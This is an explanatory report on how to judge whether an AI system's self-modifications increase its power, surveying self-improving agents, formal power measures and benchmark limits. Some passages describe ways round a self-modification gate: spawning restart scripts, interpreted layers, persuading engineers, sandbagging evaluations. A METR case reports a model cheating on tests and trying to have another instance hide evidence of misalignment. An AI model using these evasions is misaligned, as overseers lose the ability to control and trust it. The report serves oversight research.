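# Deciding which self-modifications make an AI system more powerful

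## Changes an AI system can make to itself, and the test they have to pass

A self-modification is a change to an AI system's weights, code, prompts, memory, tools or permissions that the system itself proposes or makes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and prompts are its standing instructions in ordinary language. Programs built around large language models already rewrite their own source code and prompts and add to their tools. Many such changes don't make a system better at getting things done. Others make it more powerful, which for now can mean that it could achieve a wide range of goals better than before. A developer who wants a person to review every power-increasing change, but doesn't have the staff to review all changes, needs a test to tell the two kinds apart.

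A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits files and runs the tests. The model sits inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. In one such agent, a line of the scaffold limits it to three attempts at each bug. Its logs show that it often runs out of attempts on bugs it had nearly fixed, so it proposes raising the limit to ten. Would this change make the agent more powerful?

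Raising an agent's limit from three attempts to ten can make it much more capable, even though the model's weights and knowledge stay the same. Suppose each attempt fixes a given bug with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and a test suite reliably shows when an attempt has worked. Three attempts then succeed with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and ten succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the agent has no test suite and cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one, the seven extra attempts help very little. If the limit only governs how often the scaffold re-sends a request when the network drops, the edit is routine maintenance. Because the effect depends on the scaffold, nobody can tell from the edited line alone whether the edit makes the system more powerful.

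### The parts of the test

The proposer is whatever generates the candidate change, here the agent itself. The classifier is the procedure that determines whether the change increases power. The gate is the classifier plus the scaffold's response to its result, which is to apply the change, refuse it or send it to a person. Clearing a change means letting it through as not power-increasing, and escalating it means sending it to a person to decide.

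| | The change increases power | The change does not increase power |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier clears it** | Missed increase | Correct |
| **The classifier flags it** | Correct | False alarm |

Missing an increase in power is the dangerous error, and it is also harder to notice than a false alarm. If a false alarm goes to a person for review, the reviewer will find the mistake, but nobody has a particular reason to recheck a change that the classifier has cleared.

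A classifier is sound if it never clears a power-increasing change, and complete if it clears every change that does not increase power. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by flagging every change, and completeness alone by clearing every change, but neither approach separates the changes that increase power from those that don't.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these ideas. It treats the current agent as a program p and the proposed replacement as a program q, which might be a code patch, a rewritten prompt, a new set of weights or a new policy for using tools. The gate is a function V(p, q) that must always halt and return 1 (approve) or 0 (reject). In practice, it might be a suite of regression tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. An agent's real quality is a score J, which may be impossible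 to compute. The gate is sound if it approves only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it approves whenever J(q) > J(p).

These definitions need adapting, because the gate that Moser and colleagues study approves *improvements*, and the error they worry about is approving something that is not an improvement. The error here is clearing a change that increases power. Write C(p, q) = 1 when the classifier clears the change. Then C is sound if C(p, q) = 1 only when q is no more powerful than p, and complete if C(p, q) = 1 whenever q is no more powerful than p. The logical form is the same, but a patch that their gate should approve as a genuine improvement will often be one that a power classifier should flag. Two of their observations still apply. The procedure has to finish and return an answer, and a proposer that can predict the gate's decisions can shape its proposals to pass. The second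 observation matters a good deal when the proposer is the system that stands to gain.

### Why anyone wants the test

The usual starting point is an argument about incentives by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He considers a system that has a goal, can foresee the effects of its actions and picks the actions most likely to serve the goal. Those actions include changing its own software or hardware. A better algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards, so finding one is far more beneficial than most other actions. This reasoning applies whatever the goal is, so writers on AI safety speak of a convergent incentive, meaning that systems with quite different goals all have reason to pursue the same means. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

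A change that subtly altered a system's goals would, judged by its present goals, do damage for the rest of its existence, so Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything. But if a self-modification serves its goals, he expects the system to "treat any barriers as problems to solve". If it cannot access its own machine code, it may build proxy agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add an interpreted layer on top of its basic code and make its changes there, leaving the source code unchanged. He calls the attempt to stop self-improvement hopeless and would rather make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

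Omohundro argues from first principles about "sufficiently powerful" systems that choose actions by their foreseen consequences. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, holds that not every goal produces such sub-goals and that not every intelligent system is a goal-seeking agent in the relevant sense. Today's self-modifying agents do not settle the dispute, because they edit themselves on researchers' instructions. In one 2026 system, described below, the first prompt for the self-editing component is a single line instructing it to modify any part of its codebase. The gate therefore receives proposals whether or not Omohundro is right. His argument adds a prediction about how a capable, goal-directed proposer would behave after the gate rejected its proposal.

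Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, drew a different conclusion from the same incentive. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, describes an early powerful AI that is built from algorithms people understand and does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come from scale, such as a very large computing cluster, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it works on. This design would make several hard problems much simpler, including how to keep dangerous capabilities within limits and whether a system's properties survive when it rewrites itself, which is called reflective stability. The AI would lack whatever capability self-improvement would have brought, and the entry leaves open whether such an AI could be the first to reach any important threshold.

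Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* argues that the first general AIs should probably not improve themselves as fast as they can, because large capability gains between training and use are a main reason to expect alignment to be hard. If the incentive to improve remains, the system would by default search for ways to defeat a naive block, and the builders' only defence would be one the system is trying to disable. The article proposes removing the incentive, but says that nobody knows how to do this.

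In a long comment under the Arbital entry on non-self-improving agents, one reader argues that self-modification is not meaningfully different from AI systems doing AI design, which people already do with powerful computational tools. If people can control one year's AI systems, the commenter argues, using them to help design the next year's models adds no great difficulty. If people cannot, an AI that designs successors against their wishes is a symptom of an earlier failure of control. Yudkowsky replies that he expects AI-made algorithms to help hardly at all with control. He worries about the point at which AI-designed algorithms change so much that existing methods for seeing inside a system stop working. Neither persuades the other, but the objection is useful to anyone building a classifier. If editing oneself and designing another AI are the same activity, a test that covers only self-edits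 is arbitrarily narrow.

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They presented a list of red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says, under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A separate red line forbids an AI system from taking actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".

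The wording limits what a system is *able* to do, which is stricter than a rule about what it does. It requires assistance as well as approval, so a signature alone would not be enough. It does not settle whether approving a two-week run counts as approving each edit within the run. A person who must approve every improvement also has to know which changes are improvements, so the classifier is still needed. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show by rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers should demonstrate this to domestic authorities.

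### Systems that edit themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, first circulated in 2003, describes the oldest of these designs, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its test is very strict, because the program makes a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile by a formal standard the designer has supplied. In this report's terms, this is a test for improvements, and a great many increases in power would pass it.

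In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test each edit instead of requiring a proof that it will help. They argue that such a proof is impossible in practice because an edit's effect depends on the model and the task. A testing tool that suits one setup, for example, may confuse the agent in another. Their system starts from a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own Python code. It can change its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the weights of the underlying model. It also has no control over the archive that stores all the variants or the rule that picks which variant to modify next.

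The test for keeping an edit is lenient. A new variant enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. The system uses benchmark scores later, when it picks parents. A variant's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks drawn from real Python repositories, two ancestors of the best final agent scored below their own parents, so a test that required each variant to at least match its parent's score would have discarded them.

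Over 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights did not change. The edits behind the gains included finer tools for viewing and replacing text, and a workflow, similar to the retry limit, that made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues then tested the finished scaffold with models other than the one it had evolved with. Compared with the original scaffold, it raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same edits added 10 points with one model and about 40 with the other, so a classifier given only the edits could not have predicted the size of the gain.

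The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit one important component, the handwritten procedure that tells it where to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. In the main experiments the evaluation and the selection of parents stay fixed, though a preliminary experiment lets the system change the selection rule too. The test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper, and from 0.060 to 0.372 on designing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The first gain somewhat overstates the improvement, because the initial agent scored zero for producing answers in the wrong format.

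A transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* is more relevant to the test. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics and had them grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The hyperagents scored 0.0, as did the unevolved agent. Each meta agent then had 50 rounds to produce better graders. The unevolved one had a median score of 0.0, while the evolved ones reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave nearly the whole gain (0.620), while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

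Formatting errors again explain some of the distance from zero. But the unevolved meta agent had 50 rounds to fix the formatting and, in the median run, did not. A classifier that compared grading scores before and after the evolution would have found 0.0 both times and cleared the change, missing an increase in the ability to make further improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also derived from the 2025 system, applies a similar idea by judging an agent on its whole line of descendants.

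*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) extends the system's search to its evaluators, which set the standards for success. A new evaluator takes over only if it passes a check against ground truth that no evaluator controls. Such a check guards against the drift that can occur when a system evaluates its own work.

None of these systems contains a power classifier. They are built to find increases in power, and their gates check whether a variant runs or how well it scores. For safety, the experimenters run the agents in isolated containers, cap their time and computing resources, and log the code changes for people to read. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that such safeguards may come under strain as self-improving systems grow more capable, but that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

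### Where self-modification stops

The definition at the start of this section has two parts, what changes and who proposes the change, and neither has a precise boundary.

Ordinary learning changes the weights, which are part of the system. The definition excludes training run by engineers because the system doesn't propose the changes. The case is less clear for a system that picks its own training examples or decides when to update. In his reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky concedes that one can call a network in training "improving itself", but he sets the case aside because people still understand the algorithm. Another reader there asks about an agent that begins with one set of learned features and gradually replaces them with much better ones, perhaps reaching general intelligence, and gets no answer. Yudkowsky's distinction depends on whether people can still follow what is going on. That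 is a sensible concern, but it doesn't separate changes by how much power they add, since a system that people fully understand can become much more powerful by training on more data.

Notes kept in memory can also change how an agent behaves, though they look even more harmless. The hyperagents wrote themselves a persistent memory that nobody had asked for. One entry recorded that the reviewer from round 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that the one from round 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. The hyperagents consulted such entries in later rounds when they rewrote the code. The line between a note and an instruction is thin for a language model, which reads both as text before it acts. A note giving the address of a file is data, but a note to run the tests before submitting works like a change to the prompt, which is why the definition counts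 memory. An agent may write hundreds of notes a day, so a gate that treats each one as a proposed self-modification will have a long queue.

An AI system can also write a separate program to help with its task. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points to Inspect, an evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute publishes. The stock agent in Inspect has tools for running shell commands and Python, so by default it can write a small diagnostic program halfway through a task and run it. Frozen weights are therefore not sufficient evidence that a system's abilities have stopped growing. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), does this routinely, developing its own tools while it works on a problem. If an agent saves a forty-line script and calls it again the next day, the script is a new tool and plainly a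 self-modification. Deleting the script after an hour shortens how long the agent has the extra ability, but doesn't change what the agent could do during that hour.

More generally, a system that can run arbitrary computations can run a program that behaves like some other agent, and then do whatever that agent would do, without changing its own code. This is Omohundro's interpreted layer. Imitating a program this way can be slower than running it directly on the machine, and the size of the slowdown is a fair measure of how much a ban on self-editing achieves. A system that is allowed to write and execute machine code loses no speed. One confined to a high-level language might run ten to a hundred times slower. One that had to work everything out on paper would be billions of times slower, so the ban would greatly limit what it could do. The coding agents described above are at the fast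 end of this range.

This argument has a limit, because a system gains no new permissions by imitating another. A web page can run a simulated browser, but that browser cannot open files that the page could not open. So a developer who controls what a system can read, send and start still has control over it, whatever programs it runs within those limits. This control is weaker when the system interacts with people, who may be persuaded to give it more access, just as text on a web page can persuade a reader to install something.

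The words "modify itself" don't cover training a successor, so IDAIS was wise to name it. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that there is little practical difference between the two. It is the standard example of a self-modifying system, but each agent in it writes a changed copy of itself instead of editing itself in place, and the original stays in the archive with the copy. Zhang and colleagues also envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new underlying model, but they left this out of the 2025 experiments because it was too expensive and complicated.

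Drexler argues that implementing new capabilities does not require self-modification. So-called self-improvement mechanisms, he says, have no special connection with agents and would speed up ordinary research and development first. He expects AI technology to improve recursively across many distributed systems, rather than through a single opaque agent rebuilding itself. For example, one system might tune a compiler, a second might use the faster compiler to train a better code model, and a third might use that model to improve the first system. Together the three have modified themselves, but a classifier that inspects one system at a time will not detect this, because no system has edited itself.

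Renting more compute changes no code, but it belongs here because power, as the term is used here, includes a system's resources as well as its capabilities and permissions. Omohundro lists acquiring resources as a separate drive from self-improvement, though for the same reason, that it helps with almost any goal. The designers of Arbital's non-self-improving agent would get their advantage from a huge cluster. Such a system can become far more powerful without ever modifying itself if somebody doubles the cluster. Raising the retry limit is partly a case of this too, since ten attempts use more computing than three.

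Last, a system can get a person to make the change. If the agent files a request to raise its limit and an engineer sets it to 10, the agent proposed the change and the definition covers it. If the agent instead writes in every failure report that it ran out of attempts, and an engineer raises the limit after a month, the change enters the repository under the engineer's name and bypasses any gate for self-modifications. This can happen without scheming, and the reports might be accurate. The red line helps little here because the persuaded engineer has supplied both the approval and the assistance it requires. IDAIS's separate line on deception would apply if the reports misled people about what the system could do.

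### What a ban on self-editing leaves open

A rule that forbids a system to edit itself has some advantages. A developer can enforce much of it by making the scaffold's files read-only, which closes the easiest route to self-modification and keeps the running code the same as the code that people reviewed. Arbital offers a human parallel for how a system might get around such a rule. People cannot modify their own brains, so they made calculators, which do arithmetic differently from the way brains do it. An AI might find similar workarounds if there is a wide gap between how it thinks and how it would need to think to best achieve its goals, and constant supervision might catch most of them but not all.

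The coding agent has a simpler way around its limit. Suppose its scaffold is read-only and the limit stays at three attempts. The agent can still use its shell to write a short script that starts a fresh copy of the agent on the same bug each time the last copy gives up, and stops when the tests pass. Four copies can make up to twelve attempts, two more than the agent asked for, while the limit in the scaffold is still three. To catch this, the gate has to cover the processes the agent can start and the computing power it can use, as well as the files it can edit, and the classifier has to judge what the agent can do with all of them together.

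## What it means for a change to increase power

The coding agent fixes more bugs with the script that restarts it, even though the model learns nothing from the script. A classifier that only checked what the model had learned would not flag this change, so a definition of power has to include more than learning.

### Skill, speed, resources and permissions

A change can raise a system's skill at tasks, make its work faster or cheaper, give it more resources, or widen its permissions. Any one of these can happen without the other three.

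Suppose again that each attempt by the coding agent takes an hour and fixes a given bug with probability 0.2. Training that raises this probability to 0.3 increases the agent's skill, because the agent fixes more bugs while working at the same pace, with the same budget and access.

Suppose instead that the agent proposes a caching scheme that lets it compute the same answers ten times faster. If nobody is waiting for the fix, the speedup hardly matters. If the fix has to go out within the hour, the agent has time for ten attempts instead of one, and its chance of success rises from 20% to 89%. Making each attempt ten times cheaper does the same for an agent on a fixed budget.

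A thousand dollars of cloud credit lets an agent rent more machines and run many attempts in parallel, although no single attempt gets better or faster. If the agent is also allowed to release code without review, the same patches go straight to customers, even though its skill, speed and budget haven't changed.

The four can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the agent swaps its model for a smaller one that runs twenty times as fast but fixes the bug with probability only 0.1 per attempt. Its skill has halved, but it can make twenty attempts within the hour, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A benchmark that gave each model a single attempt would show a decline.

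METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, assessed some of these separately for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It estimated that the model could handle software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It also judged that nothing critical for risk had changed in the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do).

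A formal definition can easily omit one of the four. The general version of Moser and colleagues' theorem about self-improvement requires a quality score that depends only on the function a program computes. Two programs with the same outputs then get the same score, however long each takes, so a power classifier built on such a score would not count the tenfold speed-up as an increase in power.

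### POWER: an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and then turn the phrase into a formula. They work with a Markov decision process, a model of the world that consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. For each R, the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total reward that an agent starting in state s could expect to collect. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that is t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. The goals come from a probability distribution D. Then

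POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor in front turns a long discounted sum back into an amount per step.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with n doors, each leading to a room that it can never leave. Each room's reward per step is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best plan is to enter the room with the highest reward. If that room gives a reward of M per step and the discount factor is γ, the agent collects γM + γ²M + γ³M and so on after it leaves the junction, which adds up to γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, so POWER here is the average of the highest of n draws. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so this average is n/(n + 1).

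One door therefore gives a POWER of 1/2, two doors give 2/3, and three give 3/4. Each further door adds less, and going from 100 doors to 101 adds only about 0.0001. Doors are a fair model of permissions, and also of resources if money or computing time gives the system options it would otherwise lack.

Calculating POWER requires knowing every transition probability, choosing D and working out the best possible behaviour for each goal. Turner and colleagues point to software that does this for small deterministic environments, but nobody has the transition probabilities for a coding agent with internet access.

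The formula also assumes that the agent already behaves optimally for whatever goal it has, so a gain in skill can't raise its POWER. Turner and colleagues concede that this gives odd results. For example, some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but few people would say a ticket buyer has the power to win it. In an appendix, they replace the best possible policy with the best policy the agent knows about. Their example is an agent that can reach five end states, three of them easily and each of the other two only by taking one specific action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, and an agent that cares only about where it ends up, the revised measure is 1/2 while the agent acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent knows how to reach the three easy end states and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five, whereas ordinary POWER is 5/6 in all three cases.

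The revised measure is much closer to what a power classifier needs, because a self-modification that improves planning changes its value. But using it requires knowing what the system would do under every goal in D, which is about as hard as knowing how capable the system is. Neither version counts the time an agent spends thinking between steps, so the tenfold speed-up affects them only if the modeller includes elapsed time in the environment.

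### Empowerment: influence without goals

Choosing a distribution over goals is awkward, and one family of measures avoids it. Empowerment, as *Empowerment* (2013) sets it out, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. In symbols,

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the action, S′ the later sensor state and I their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all the ways p(a) of choosing actions at random. If every action leads to the same place, empowerment is zero. In a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so two doors give 1 bit and three give log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

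Calculating empowerment doesn't require a goal, but it does require a model of the environment's dynamics, a number of steps to look ahead and a choice of what the agent can sense. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while it is operating, even when all of these have been specified.

The maximum in empowerment covers every action the agent could take, whether or not it ever takes them, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). A gain in skill therefore changes neither empowerment nor ordinary POWER. Empowerment also counts only influence that the agent can observe, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). For example, permission to send emails would not increase the empowerment of an agent that never learns what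 the emails did.

The most serious problem with using empowerment to measure power is that it leaves out goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person who has one of four possible goals and three moves to reach it, while a robot controls the surroundings. Under one robot policy, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals but cannot reach any goal, and their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. Under another, the switches are frozen but the person can reach any of the four goals, and their empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. A classifier that relied on empowerment would record the change from the first policy to the second as a loss of 5.30 bits and approve it. It would miss a clear increase in power, since the person could reach none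 of the goals before the change and can reach any of them after it.

Because one could object that the switchboard is contrived, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran 1,000 random environments. Every outcome in these was a possible goal, which favours agreement between the measures. They ranked states by empowerment and by a score based on how attainable the goals were, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical order. That correlation is too weak for a test in which wrongly clearing even one modification matters.

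Two variants restore some of what empowerment leaves out. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts only the action sequences that fit within an agent's budget, so extra resources can raise the total. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) computes an estimate from records of what an agent did and proposes it as a proxy for agentic capability. Those records depend on the agent's model, prompt and memory, so an edit to any of these can change the estimate. Measures of realised influence can mislead, however. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a closely related quantity drops to zero for an agent that pursues a fixed goal deterministically, however often it succeeds.

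### Attainable utility: a list of goals

Between an average over all goals and no goals at all lies a short list. Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at one particular goal if it pursued it from now on. Turner and two co-authors built a method on this idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), to discourage agents from causing side effects. A designer picks auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N. For each of them, Q_i(s, a) is the value the agent could still attain after taking action a in state s. The penalty for an action is its total distance from doing nothing, written ∅:

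penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Because of the vertical bars, the measure penalizes losing an ability as much as gaining one. A test for increases in power would remove the bars and count only the goals whose value goes up. Both versions require a list of goals and the best attainable value for each, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) names as a main limitation of the original method. These are again the values of optimal behaviour, so neither version counts gains in skill. Neither version counts an increase in an ability that is irrelevant to all the listed goals, either.

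Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a simpler version that averages the change in expected value one step ahead across k auxiliary scores. One of these scores is 1 if the assistant's values and their weights are unchanged, and 0 otherwise. This score directly detects self-modifications that change the system's values, but would miss most that change its capabilities.

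### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from behaviour. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) an agent π is any rule that takes the history of its observations, rewards and actions and returns its next action. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, in keeping with the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

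This measure does respond to skill, because it scores what the agent would actually do. But nobody can compute it, because no algorithm returns K for every input, so Legg and Hutter can only offer approximations. The measure treats an agent as a map from histories to actions, so a faster agent with the same map gets the same score. Money and permissions don't affect the score either, since the formula evaluates every agent in the same environments. Even a large gain in skill can barely change the score if it applies only to complicated environments, because an environment whose shortest description is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight.

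### What a benchmark can establish

To measure the capability of real systems, developers mostly rely on benchmarks, or on training compute as a cruder proxy. A benchmark score is normally a lower bound on capability. An agent that solves 60 out of 100 tasks without cheating has shown that it can solve those 60, but it may also be able to solve some of the other 40 with a better prompt, the right tools or more attempts.

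Elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out what a system can do, can matter more than the choice of model. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about three times as high in the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved as in the original scaffold.

A power classifier relies on the difference between two scores, so errors in either score can distort its result. Suppose an agent scores 50% both before and after a change. If both scores are lower bounds, the true ones might be 55% and 80%, a 25-point gain that the test missed. A measured rise from 50% to 60% is also weak evidence of added power, because the old prompt may just happen to suit the new version better. Putting equal effort into getting the best performance from each version doesn't solve this, because the same scaffold can suit one model much better than another.

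Cheating can push a score above what a system could do honestly, and then the score is no longer even a lower bound. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ran into this problem. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can keep running.

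METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

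| How METR scored a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both, but METR's tasks no longer give reliable results at that length. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR wrote that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement".

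METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The two findings are less independent than they look, partly because METR used OpenAI's scores and partly because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR states that this review changed none of its conclusions.

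A power classifier could not adopt METR's standard rule without changes. A model that extracts a hidden answer has failed the programming task, but it has also shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in its environment, an ability that matters a good deal for power. Scoring the attempt as a failure ignores that evidence, but the model would get credit for programming it did not do if the attempt were scored as a success.

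Whether a self-modification raises or lowers a model's score can depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a self-modification makes a model cheat less but doesn't affect its abilities. Some of its new, honest attempts will succeed and others will fail. Its score will therefore rise if cheating counts as failure and fall if cheating counts as success, so the change would be flagged as an increase in power only under the first rule. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so a small edit to either could have the same effect.

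A system may also do badly on a test on purpose, so its score can understate its capability, meaning what it can do when it tries. A proposer that wants its change cleared has a reason to do its best on the old version and hold back on the new one so that the scores match. Better prompts and more attempts will not necessarily expose this, because a deliberate mistake can look just like a genuine one.

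METR's post describes some of what Sol would need to hold back, but doesn't show that it did. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents that included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was overt enough to catch, and wrote that it could worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

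### When the answer depends on the baseline

Even with perfect measurement, whether some changes increase power would depend on which version of the system they are compared with. This applies even to bug fixes, which can seem harmless because they only make a system do what its builders intended. Suppose an engineer's update breaks the coding agent's search tool in March, and in April the agent proposes a repair. The repair would make the agent more powerful than it is in April, but no more powerful than it was in February.

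*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* distinguishes three baselines for judging a change. The starting state is the world as it was at the outset. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing on that one occasion. If a tool worked in February, broke on its own in March, and was later repaired by the agent, the repair is neutral relative to a February starting state. It is an increase by the other two baselines, because the tool would still be broken if the agent had done nothing. But if the agent broke the tool, the repair is also neutral by the inaction baseline, since an agent that had never acted would still have a working tool.

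The choice of baseline affects which changes a gate flags. Suppose that in March people deliberately removed the agent's permission to start new processes, and in April it proposes a way to get the permission back. The change gives the agent no more power than it had in February, so a classifier with a February baseline would clear it. Stepwise inaction flags the change, but it also flags every legitimate repair. It gives little protection against changes that matter only in combination, because it compares each one with the moment just before.

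Whether removing a refusal makes a model more powerful also depends on what is compared. Suppose a model can write code that breaks into a server but refuses when a user requests it, and an edit to its weights stops the refusal. If capability means what the model can do when it tries, the edit leaves capability unchanged. It also leaves ordinary POWER unchanged, because that measure assumes the best possible behaviour. But the user can now get working attack code, and Legg and Hutter's measure can rise because the model's map from histories to actions is different.

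Almost everyone would agree that removing a refusal filter from a system's scaffold widens the system's permissions. It would be strange to judge the removal differently because a developer had built the refusal into the weights instead. A cautious classifier should treat both kinds of refusal as limits on permissions and flag the removal of either.

A safety patch can raise one kind of power and lower another. Suppose the agent with five end states from Turner and colleagues' appendix has been acting at random, and a patch makes it predict the result of each action before it acts, so that it can avoid one forbidden end state. By predicting results, it can also find its way to two of the others. The patch lowers ordinary POWER from 5/6 to 4/5, because four end states are available instead of five. It raises the revised measure from 1/2 to 2/3, because the agent can now choose the better of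 two states instead of ending up somewhere at random. A classifier that cleared every change labelled as a safety fix would therefore clear this patch, even though it makes the agent a better planner.

### When the answer depends on the goals

Suppose 1% of the goals in D depend on scheduling, and a better calendar tool raises the agent's success at them from 50% to 90%. Its average success over all goals rises by 0.4 percentage points. If any rise counts as an increase in power, then almost every useful change is one, and the classifier can clear very few of them. If only rises of at least one point count, the classifier can clear this tool. But for an agent that works as an executive's assistant, half of the goals might depend on scheduling, and the same tool would add 20 points. A version of the tool that reads everyone's diary and sends invitations in a manager's name would also widen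 the agent's permissions.

The goals matter most when a change trades one skill for another. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate at coding from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers its success rate at writing prose from 0.6 to 0.2. Its average success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.55 if the two skills count equally, but rises if coding gets more than four-sevenths of the weight.

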